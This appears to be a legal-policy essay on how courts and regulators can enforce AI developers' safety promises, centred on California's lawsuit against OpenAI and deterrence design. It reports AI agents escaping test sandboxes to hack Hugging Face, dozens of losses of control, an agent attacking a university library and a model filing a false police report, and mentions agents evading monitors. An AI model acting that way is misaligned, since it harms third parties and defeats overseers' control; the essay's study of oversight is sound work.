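Lower courts disagree about how far *Jarkesy* reaches. According to *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, one court relied on *Jarkesy* to throw out an FTC order that told a tax company to stop deceptively advertising "free" tax preparation but did not fine it. The article's author works for Democracy Forward, which represented supporters of the FCC's process, and he thinks some courts have read *Jarkesy* too broadly. If more courts read it that way, a federal agency might need to go to court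 even to stop a developer from repeating a false safety claim. The Supreme Court has also agreed to hear a case about fines on employers of foreign farm workers, and its decision could change the public rights exception.

None of this binds the states, because the Seventh Amendment applies only to the federal government. New York's new AI office can therefore impose its small daily fines without a jury, unless the state's own constitution prevents it. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that a company has no right to a jury when the government sues it for penalties under the state's main consumer protection law. A single judge will therefore probably decide the most important American case so far about a developer's safety promises.

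### California's two claims against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed that case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls. It is about the Hugging Face attack and what Bonta says are many similar incidents. No court has ruled on any of his allegations.

His first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent under the UCL, the state needs to show only that it was likely to deceive the public. Unlike in ordinary fraud, the state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

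In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state attributes several assurances to OpenAI:

- It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage in the real world.

The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI deliberately removed protections for testing, "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and broke its internal policies.

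The assurances about oversight and monitoring look the hardest to defend. OpenAI has admitted that it did not run its monitors of agents' written reasoning on the tests that led to the attack. But it monitored much of its other internal work, so a lot depends on exactly what it said and what it was referring to. The assurance about sandboxes is easier to defend, because the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The state points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Bonta can use those warnings to show that the company knew the danger, while OpenAI can use them to argue that it never told the public its research was safe.

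OpenAI might also argue that it was describing its research and not advertising a product. Nike tried a similar defence after an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it in 1998 over its public statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that consumer protection law can cover what a company says about its own operations in order to keep its customers. A company's account of how it tests its models seems similar to such statements.

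Bonta's second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the public shares, such as a road or a river. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, government bodies and internet users outweighs its value to society. This claim doesn't depend on a promise, so it could also apply to a developer that had made no safety commitments.

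Judges have disagreed about how far to extend nuisance law. California's courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to a drug company's opioid sales, and threw out a $465 million judgment. Bonta's claim is in one way more traditional than either, because it concerns a dangerous activity rather than a product the company sold. However, the agents' known victims are a limited number of organisations, and much of the harm he describes is the risk of something worse.

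### The remedies and OpenAI's reply

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return anything it gained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the judge counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total would be much larger if the judge counted every misleading message that reached a Californian. In California's suit against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, the judge counted individual marketing communications as violations, and an appeals court upheld $302 million of the resulting penalties in 2022.

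OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and mentioned its technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards.

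That reply could help OpenAI against the allegation that its testing was unreasonable. If every leading developer had the same trouble, OpenAI could argue that its testing was no less careful than was normal at the time. The reply is no defence to the deception claim, because if OpenAI told the public that it watched its agents constantly when it did not, the statement was false regardless of other companies' failures.

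The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). His office says the company left "detailed questions" unanswered (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). It also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Pusateri told NPR that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

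The lawsuit gives Bonta a stronger way to get answers. In discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant evidence, his lawyers can demand internal messages and question OpenAI's staff under oath. If OpenAI disobeyed an order to produce evidence, the judge could fine it or, in an extreme case, decide an issue against it.

OpenAI can likewise test the state's account, and at least one point in the complaint needs testing. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, OpenAI's staff made the connection themselves and then told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced the attack publicly, so the state may mean that OpenAI relied on that announcement. Witnesses and dated messages should resolve the discrepancy.

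### Why SB 53 is not one of the claims

On its first page, the complaint cites the UCL, a general consumer protection law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, an 1872 provision that lets public officials act against a nuisance. The most prominent enforcement case in the first state with a frontier AI safety law therefore makes no claim under that law, SB 53. The $2,500 penalty comes from the UCL, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

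The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, by arguing that OpenAI broke the UCL when it broke SB 53. The UCL makes a violation of any other law "independently actionable", as *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains. The allegation that OpenAI ignored its internal policies comes closest to alleging a breach of SB 53. But SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, and many of a company's internal policies may not be in that framework.

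A prosecutor has good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only some subjects and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Its penalty section provides for fines, while the UCL also lets a judge order a company to change its behaviour. It would be awkward for the state to argue that OpenAI should have reported the July attack under SB 53, because a state official had already told legislators that the attack fell below the threshold. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill.

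Those reasons explain why Bonta used the UCL, but not why he left out SB 53, since one lawsuit can include claims under several laws. The most likely explanation is that his lawyers either thought SB 53 did not fit the facts well or lacked the evidence so far to prove a violation. They may add a claim later if discovery shows that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. Leaving SB 53 out doesn't show that OpenAI complied with it.

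It does suggest that legislators made SB 53 too narrow for this kind of incident. According to a California Assembly analysis, before passing the bill they limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, added the good-faith exemption, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Without the actual-harm requirement, California might have received a report on the events of late May.

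Other states can copy Bonta's approach without passing an AI law. Florida had already combined claims of deception and public nuisance in a lawsuit over ChatGPT in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. At least eight states had sued OpenAI by the time Bonta did. Those cases concern harm to the chatbot's users rather than how the company tests its models, but they use the same kinds of general law.

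### Suits by private groups

On 12 November, four days before Bonta, four nonprofits sued five developers at once. The plaintiffs are the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, whose firm published the complaint. Another of their lawyers works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which has sued OpenAI separately over the Hugging Face attack.

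Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the UCL alone and seeks an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The plaintiffs allege that the companies are building systems they have no reliable way to control. Their examples include an OpenAI agent that tried to hack a university's digital library and an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

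| | California's suit | The nonprofits' suit |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Legal claims | UCL and public nuisance | UCL |
| What the plaintiffs want | Orders, penalties, and the return of money and profits | An injunction |
| Evidence before suing | Subpoenas and OpenAI's answers to officials | Public information |
| Must the plaintiff have lost something? | No | Yes, money or property |

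The last of these differences could end the nonprofits' case early. Until 2004 almost anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf. California's voters then restricted private suits to people and organisations that have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a medical association met this test because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. Public Citizen and the others could argue that their staff also spent time responding to the companies' conduct. They would have to show that the work was a response to a particular practice, and they couldn't count the cost of preparing the lawsuit or create an injury just to be able to sue.

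The breadth of the case is another difficulty, because California judges can decline a UCL claim that would require them to regulate a complicated industry, especially if a legislature or agency is better placed to do so. The plaintiffs write that "Defendants must be stopped," but a judge would want to know which practice to stop and how to tell whether the companies had obeyed. A judge could grant a request for monitors on every hacking test much more easily than a request to halt development.

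Private plaintiffs might be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly. Only the attorney general may sue for the act's fines, but California courts have sometimes let plaintiffs base a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on a law they could not enforce directly. A nonprofit that could prove a financial loss might therefore ask a court to order a developer to follow its published framework. The developer would answer that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general, and no court has settled the point.

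One advantage of a private suit, such as Public Citizen's, is that it can continue even if an attorney general loses interest and drops the public case. The nonprofits also sued five companies, so no company can complain of being singled out.

### What a trial offers and how long it takes

A lawsuit can make evidence public before anyone testifies. Bonta's complaint disclosed OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control. Filings in California courts are normally public, though a judge can seal trade secrets. A trial would also let outsiders hear OpenAI's managers explain why they let the tests continue. No voluntary report has covered their reasons.

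The judge has no investigation to defend and has not negotiated with the company. OpenAI can see the state's evidence, cross-examine its witnesses, call its own experts and appeal. These protections are better than those the European Commission offers before it fines a company, and they should make a finding of breach more convincing to people who distrust the prosecutor.

These cases also take a long time. California sued Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh in 2016, and the company ran out of appeals in 2023. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a settlement of $305 million. Starting with an agency doesn't necessarily make a case faster. The FCC's case came from news reports in 2018, and eight years later no jury had heard it. If a case against OpenAI lasted into the 2030s, the judgment would concern obsolete systems.

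A prosecutor can shorten the wait by asking for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. When officials in California show that they will probably win, judges generally presume that waiting would harm the public more than an injunction would harm the company, unless the company proves otherwise. Within months, such an order could require monitors on dangerous tests. It would be provisional and based on incomplete evidence, and OpenAI could appeal against it.

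A judge also has no staff who can interpret an agent's transcript, so the judge has to choose between the experts each side hires. California judges can appoint a neutral expert, but most of the obvious candidates have worked for a developer or accepted access from one. For the deception claim, a judge can compare a public statement with internal emails without much technical help. A mistake is more likely on the nuisance claim, because the judge would have to understand what the models could do, how strong the sandbox was and what other developers did at the time to decide whether the danger of a test outweighed its value.

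### Settlements that leave no finding

Most civil cases settle before trial. The company avoids further expense and bad publicity, and the state gets changes sooner. But the company usually admits nothing, so nobody establishes whether it broke its promise. After losing in California's Supreme Court, Nike settled Kasky's lawsuit in 2003 by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike's statements about those factories were true.

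Judges can do little about this. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the SEC and the bank Citigroup, largely because he had no established facts to judge it by. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that he had used the wrong test. It said judges should ask whether a settlement is fair and reasonable, and need not require the parties to prove the allegations.

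If OpenAI broke a similar promise in 2028, the lack of a finding would let it say that no court had ever found it in breach. Other states and private plaintiffs would also have to prove the same facts themselves, whereas after a trial they can sometimes rely on the judgment.

Bonta could refuse to settle unless OpenAI signed a statement of facts setting out what it had promised, which monitors it ran and what its managers knew about the warnings. OpenAI would resist, since every other plaintiff would quote the statement, and it might sign only if Bonta accepted weaker safeguards or less money. The statement would probably be worth some reduction in the penalty, because a modest payment would hardly affect OpenAI, while an admission would count against it in later cases. It would be worth much less if getting it meant a long delay in fixing something dangerous.

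### Court-appointed monitors

Whether a case ends in a settlement or a judgment, someone has to check that the company does what it agreed to or was ordered to do. A judge can appoint a monitor, who examines the company from inside and reports to the court. The judge then decides how to respond to any failure to comply.

The closest precedent for AI is the antitrust case against Microsoft. In 2002 a court judgment required Microsoft, among other things, to give competitors the technical information they needed to build software that worked with Windows. The judgment also created a committee of three software experts. The governments that had sued picked one member, Microsoft picked another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, gave it offices, and let it read source code and interview employees. The committee's engineers tested the technical documents by trying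 to build software from them, and found serious defects. Partly because of these defects, the court extended its oversight until 2011.

No judge could have found those defects by reading the documents. But a future court should not copy the rule that made the committee's findings inadmissible if the governments accused Microsoft of breaking the judgment. Government lawyers would have had to prove the same facts some other way.

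A company can resist a court-appointed monitor, as Apple did. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, and appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its compliance programme for two years. Apple objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview senior executives, and tried to have him removed. An appeals court rejected its challenge in 2015, when his term was nearly over. Apple would have had less to dispute if the order had settled the monitor's fees and access in advance.

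If California won, the UCL would let the judge make whatever orders were necessary to prevent further violations, which seems broad enough to include appointing a monitor. The order would need to set precise duties. An order to "use adequate safeguards" could be challenged on the same ground as the FTC's order against LabMD, which an appeals court found too vague to enforce. The judge could instead order OpenAI to follow its own 30-minute rule for pausing the activity behind the most severe alerts, and a monitor could check whether responders obeyed it.

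The rest of the arrangement might look like this:

1. The judge chooses the monitor from candidates suggested by both sides, after checking what work they have done for developers.
2. OpenAI pays the court, and the court pays the monitor, so the company cannot reward a favourable report.
3. The monitor gets the same access to logs and test environments as OpenAI's own safety staff, and can make unannounced checks.
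4. The monitor reports to the judge and the attorney general every three months, and the court publishes a version without trade secrets or unrepaired software flaws.
5. If the monitor finds a failure, the attorney general can ask the judge to enforce the order. The state would then have to prove only that OpenAI disobeyed the order, and not that its original promises were binding.
6. Either side can ask the judge to update the duties when the technology changes.

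This would remove the main weakness of a paid auditor, because OpenAI could not dismiss a monitor who criticised it. It would also give the judge the technical staff that courts lack. But the judge would have to keep the power to decide. During the Microsoft litigation, a federal appeals court stopped a trial judge from handing central questions to an outside law professor over the company's objection.

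A monitor can watch only a company that is already under a court order. If a case were against OpenAI alone, Anthropic and Google could keep running similar tests without a monitor.

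## Sanctions that deter and can be used

A developer has a financial reason to keep a costly safety promise only if breaking it would cost more. The cost of breaking it depends on the size of the penalty, the chance that anyone imposes it, and how customers and investors react.

### When a breach stops paying

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an economic choice. On this view, people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. For a company with a reputation to lose, a breach does not pay when:

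gain from the breach < (chance of sanction × size of sanction) + expected loss of reputation

A 50% chance of a $10 million fine and a 5% chance of a $100 million fine both cost a company $5 million on average. Becker pointed out that catching offenders takes police, lawyers and judges, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. If offenders cared only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on the ones caught.

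Managers may give too little weight to unlikely fines. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines whether insurers could help regulate frontier AI, reviews research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero and that managers have similar biases. Managers also tend to stay in a post for only a few years, so a fine that arrives after long litigation may fall on their successors. A moderate penalty that usually follows a breach therefore probably deters better than a huge one that almost never does, even when the average penalty per breach is the same.

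The figures in this example are invented. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue can gain $500 million by skipping a promised month of testing and releasing its model early. The table shows what it would take for each of four penalties to cancel that gain, leaving reputation aside for now.

| Maximum penalty | Cost of one violation lasting 30 days | Needed if a sanction is certain | Needed if the chance is 25% |
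|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation (California's SB 53) | $1 million | 500 violations | 2,000 violations |
| $2,500 per violation (California's Unfair Competition Law) | $2,500 | 200,000 violations | 800,000 violations |
| $1 million per day (the FRONTIER Act bill) | $30 million | 500 days | 2,000 days |
| 3% of worldwide turnover (the EU's AI Act) | $1.5 billion | One fine of a third of the maximum | The maximum fine falls short, with an expected cost of $375 million |

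The cap of $1 million per violation could not deter this breach, however good the state's investigators were, unless a court found hundreds of violations in it. The $2,500 penalty is smaller per violation, but it would total $500 million if a judge counted a separate violation for each of 200,000 Californians who saw a misleading claim about testing.

The size of a daily penalty depends heavily on when the violation ends. At $1 million a day, a developer that skips required tests owes at most $30 million if the violation ends with the month set aside for testing. If the violation continues until the developer runs the tests, it owes $500 million for a breach that stays hidden for 500 days. Legislators should prefer the second rule because it raises the penalty for well-hidden breaches, which are the least likely to be penalized.

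Of the four penalties, only the EU's rises with the size of the company. A single maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the developer thought the chance of receiving it was above one in three. At 25%, the expected fine is $125 million less than the gain, so an expected loss of reputation worth more than that would make up the difference.

It is hard to know whether reputation is worth that much. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes interviews with executives of large companies that had been through public scandals. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about their own and their company's good name. However, if no investigator, journalist or employee reveals a breach, the company loses neither money nor reputation.

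### Inspections and the chance of a penalty

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to India's data protection law. In its illustration, a company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance or risk a penalty of 2.5 billion rupees and reputational damage worth another billion. Compliance is cheaper even if the combined chance of a breach and a sanction is only about 3%. With penalties that large, the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters most.

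Many governments have not provided any way to detect violations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 39 absolute prohibitions on AI, 27 of which specified no method of detection. Of the nine bodies it classed as dedicated AI regulators, five had no enforcement powers.

Inspecting more often may achieve little on its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), who also tested reforms to pollution audits in Gujarat, ran an experiment on the regulator's own inspections there. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of the plants in their study. They also had the regulator assign the extra visits at random, so officials could not pick the plants they suspected most.

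The plants in this group became twice as likely to be inspected and twice as likely to be cited for a violation, according to the Replication Data for *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. But they were no more likely to be penalized and complied only slightly better than the others.

Duflo and colleagues reject the explanation that the regulator was unwilling to punish anyone. It often penalised extreme polluters, and it followed up the random inspections in the same way as those it chose itself. The problem was that the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. When officials chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random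 one.

An inspection deters a company to the extent that it makes a penalty more likely. Most of the extra inspections in the experiment led to nothing worse than a citation, so they barely changed the owner's incentive to comply. The experiment did not test whether random inspections would have worked better if the regulator had also penalised moderate violations.

The result suggests that an AI regulator with a small staff should first inspect developers with a record of ignored warnings or lost control, especially where tests could do serious harm. But officials need good information to choose whom to inspect. The regulator in Gujarat knew little about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator might get information about developers from incident reports and samples of agents' logs. It should still choose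 some inspections at random, to check whether auditors are honest and to find breaches at companies it does not suspect.

### Why the largest sanction may be the least credible

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a widely used model, which would cost the developer far more than most fines. But hospitals, software companies and government departments may have built their work around the model. Withdrawal would harm them even though they had broken no promise, and the developer knows they would complain loudly.

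A government may also depend on the developer's success. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI-related companies brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state budget deficit of billions of dollars into a surplus. An official who wanted to shut down either company's main product would have to explain the effect on funding for schools and roads.

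Suppose that withdrawal would cost a developer $10 billion, but that the developer thinks the authority would order it after only one breach in a hundred. The expected cost is $100 million. A $1.5 billion fine that follows one breach in three has an expected cost of $500 million, so the smaller sanction deters five times as much. (These figures are invented too.)

Ayres and Braithwaite describe the same problem at agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or revoke a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that the agency can do it only for the most extraordinary offences, so stations can commit lesser ones with little fear. Becker noted that judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe.

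Regulators also hesitate to impose heavy fines. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no governance system can prevent every failure, so a severe penalty for an isolated one is hard to justify. Some regulators' policies state or imply that a company that followed official guidance only has to correct the failure going forward.

An authority can make its strongest sanction more credible by narrowing it. It could stop the developer from releasing its next model and leave the current one in service, or close the dangerous model to new customers and give existing ones three months to switch. In late August 2026, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run, and doing so took no product away from anyone. An order to hold back a training run would hurt a developer's prospects but not its customers, so an official might be willing to sign it.

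### An enforcement pyramid for AI developers

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving regulators a series of sanctions, each a little more severe than the last. They drew it as a pyramid because regulators should settle most cases at the bottom and very few at the top. Their example starts with persuasion and goes on to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss.

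For a developer that had promised to monitor its agents during hacking tests and had not done so, the rungs might be:

1. **Discussion.** The authority asks for an explanation and agrees a date for switching on the monitors.
2. **Public warning.** If the date passes, the authority publishes a letter that quotes the promise and says what is missing.
3. **Order with outside checks.** The developer must run the monitors, and an outside verifier confirms every month that they work.
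4. **Fine.** A daily penalty runs until the developer complies. For a serious or repeated breach, the authority seeks a share of turnover.
5. **Restriction on the activity.** The developer may not run hacking tests or use the model internally until the monitors work.
6. **Halt to new models.** The developer may not train or release anything more capable, but customers keep what they have.
7. **Withdrawal.** The developer takes the model out of service, immediately if the danger is imminent and otherwise after a notice period.

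The authority imposes harsher sanctions when the developer refuses or stalls, and returns to milder ones when it puts things right. Ayres and Braithwaite call this tit-for-tat, and it suits companies with different motives. They cite Chester Bowles, who worked on price controls in the United States during the Second World War. He concluded that about 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% were likely to obey, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. Starting with persuasion keeps the goodwill of honest firms and saves money for inspections, while harsher sanctions deal with the rest.

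The pyramid also gives companies less reason to stall. A company that expects to negotiate with its regulator may put off complying, because delay saves money and may win concessions. Each level of the pyramid should therefore have a deadline. For AI, these deadlines should probably be days or weeks, since a developer that could spend six months at each level would have replaced the model before facing a fine.

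Tit-for-tat has a serious weakness when a single breach can be very profitable. If a first offence leads only to a discussion, the developer in the example can skip its month of testing, apologise and keep the $500 million. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail against a profit-maximising company that meets its regulator only once. A developer deals with its regulator repeatedly, but a single release may be worth more to it than years of good relations. The lower rungs are therefore best for breaches that are accidental or gain the developer little. The authority should start with the fine when a developer deliberately breaks a promise for a large gain, and go straight to a restriction or withdrawal when the public is in imminent danger.

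An enforcer also needs the power to take every step in a series of increasingly severe measures. The European Commission has most of these powers in some form. In California, the attorney general can talk to a company and then sue it, but he needs a judge for almost everything in between. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency, while attorneys general would seek the fines. The threat of escalation would be credible only if these officials agreed on when to hand a case from one to another.

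The evidence for the approach is encouraging but indirect. *Responsive Regulation*, a page on John Braithwaite's website, lists later studies that he thinks show it works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. His own fieldwork was in industries such as nursing homes and coal mines, where an inspector can usually see whether a problem has been fixed. An inspector would find it much harder to tell whether a monitor would catch an AI agent that is trying to evade detection.

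### A lower penalty for companies that report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a regulator can save some of the cost of investigating, without weakening deterrence, by giving developers a lower penalty if they report their own breaches. The penalty for a company that reports itself should equal the penalty for a company that gets caught, multiplied by the chance of getting caught (*r* = *ps* in the paper's notation).

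Suppose a regulator investigates 40% of developers each year, always finds any breach, and fines the developer $1.5 billion. A developer that stays silent about a breach expects to lose 40% of $1.5 billion, or $600 million. Now suppose the regulator charges a fixed penalty of $600 million to any developer that reports its own breach before an investigation begins. A developer that could gain $500 million from skipping tests still has no reason to do so, because the expected penalty is $600 million whether or not it reports the breach.

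The regulator saves money because it doesn't need to investigate companies that break the rules anyway and report it. Say there are ten developers and each investigation costs $10 million. Without self-reporting, the regulator investigates four developers a year for $40 million. If two developers commit breaches worth more than $600 million to them and report these, the regulator needs to investigate only 40% of the other eight, which averages 3.2 investigations a year and costs $32 million. Companies that dislike risk gain too, since they can pay a known $600 million instead of facing a 40% chance of paying $1.5 billion. In practice the regulator would charge slightly less than $600 million, so that companies have a clear reason to report.

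Too large a discount for reporting would leave deliberate breaches profitable. If the penalty were only $200 million, the developer could skip the tests, report itself and keep $300 million of the gain. Complete immunity would be worse for deliberate breaches. Immunity is easier to defend for accidents, because the company did not choose them for profit, but a company that is never penalized for accidents has less reason to prevent them.

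Self-reporting cannot replace investigation. If the chance of getting caught fell to 2%, a developer that stayed silent would expect to lose $30 million, and the regulator could charge no more than that to a developer that reported itself. The regulator must therefore keep investigating silent companies at the full 40% to preserve the value of the offer.

Three features of AI enforcement complicate the formula:

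- A report can lead to private lawsuits and to cases in other states. If a developer expects these to cost it an extra $200 million, the regulator has to reduce its own penalty to $400 million to get the same report.
- The deadline has to come before discovery looks likely. A discount for OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which came after the victim's own, would have rewarded the company for admitting what others were about to find out.
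- A developer may honestly not know that it has committed a breach, because its promise was vague. The regulator could offer the discount for reporting the facts, without requiring the developer to admit that they amount to a breach.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million leaves almost no room for any of this. At a 40% chance of detection, the right penalty for a company that reports its own breach would be $400,000. Saving $600,000 off the maximum is unlikely to influence a company with billions in revenue.

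### Sanctions other than fines

A fine suits a breach that has ended, when the company can pay and the court can estimate how much the company gained from the breach. Other sanctions serve different purposes, and an authority will often need to combine them.

| Sanction | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order to change practice | The breach is continuing and engineers know how to fix it | The company keeps what it has already gained |
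| Surrender of profits | The breach brought in money that a court can trace | It does not deter by itself unless detection is certain |
| Restriction on a model | The danger is still present, or the company ignores fines | It can harm customers, and the restriction may be a mistake |
| Personal liability | A senior person lied, hid evidence or knowingly ignored a warning | It can produce scapegoats and silence |

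California's case against OpenAI seeks a court order as well as penalties. The order would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). This may benefit the public more than any likely fine, since it would reduce the danger of the next test. But it is a weak deterrent to other companies. A company that expects only an order can save money by not buying monitoring systems until a judge requires them, and it is then no worse off than a company that bought them at the start.

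Surrender of profits takes away the gain but adds no punishment. If the developer in the example has a 25% chance of getting caught and would then lose its $500 million gain, it expects to lose $125 million and keep the other $375 million. A court that relied on this remedy alone would have to take four times the gain to offset the developer's expected profit. Adding the EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion would bring the total to $2 billion, and a 25% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $500 million, equal to the gain.

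The gain from a breach may also be hard to measure. Skipping a month of tests lets a company start selling a month earlier and perhaps win customers from a slower competitor, but economists for each side would disagree about how much either was worth. In the Hugging Face case there may be hardly any profit to give up, because OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage. The state would instead have to show how much the company saved by running its tests without monitors.

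A restriction on a model works even if the company cannot be deterred. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish deterring a firm from *incapacitating* it, or removing its ability to do harm. They recommend incapacitation for firms that behave irrationally, such as nursing home owners who let regulators close their homes rather than accept instructions. A developer convinced that it must build a dangerous system before its competitors do might likewise ignore fines.

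Such an order still needs a penalty behind it. Under the FRONTIER Act, disobeying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. The developer in the example takes in about $137 million a day, so if most of that came from the suspended model, it could pay the penalty for a single violation and keep the model running. The bill would also make wilful disobedience a crime, which an executive would find harder to treat as a business expense.

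Personal liability is useful because the people who decide on a breach may not otherwise bear the consequences. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alongside five OpenAI companies and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman's own conduct was "reckless and willful", but a court has yet to decide this. British financial regulation is a more systematic model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that firms must report breaches of the conduct rules for senior managers to the Financial Conduct Authority, which can penalise the managers.

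A rule like this for AI should name in advance the executive responsible for each major safety commitment. Otherwise a company could blame a junior employee. In July 2026, it could most easily have blamed the on-call staff who advised that the hacking test did not need to stop. Punishing them would teach other engineers not to put their advice in writing, and whoever had decided to run such tests without monitors would go unpunished. Liability should also require dishonesty or conscious disregard of a known danger. Decisions about new models are uncertain, and an executive who could lose her savings over an honest misjudgement may avoid asking questions whose answers could later be used against her.

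### Harms too large for any company to pay for

Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the usual sense, since they could pay for most accidents. But a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns. Suppose, again with invented figures, that skipping the tests creates a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion. If the company's total assets are worth $200 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It would still profit from a breach worth $500 million, even if a court were certain to hold it liable for all the damage.

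Concern for reputation also gives developers too little reason to prevent a serious accident. An accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 could devastate the whole AI industry, but each developer would bear only part of that loss.

Compulsory insurance could help by making a developer pay for the risk in advance, for example through higher premiums for a model without monitors. But insurers may refuse to cover the largest losses without government support. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that American nuclear operators and their insurers insisted on such support before they would go ahead, and that the government's scheme charged essentially flat rates. Flat rates give a careless company no financial reason to improve, because it pays no more than a careful one.

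For harms on this scale, the authority has to act before the disaster. It can restrict a model whose safeguards are missing, and it can punish the developer for a missing safeguard whether or not anyone gets hurt. Punishing the missing safeguard keeps the penalty within what a company can pay. A 40% chance of a $1.5 billion fine is enough to deter a breach that would gain the company $500 million, however large the disaster might have been.

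## Capture by companies and control by politicians

Even a well-chosen fine won't deter a developer that can get an official not to seek it. A company might influence the official through years of friendly contact, or by calling a politician who can dismiss the regulator's head. The same politician could also order the regulator to bring a case against a company that has done nothing wrong.

### Four ways to spoil a case

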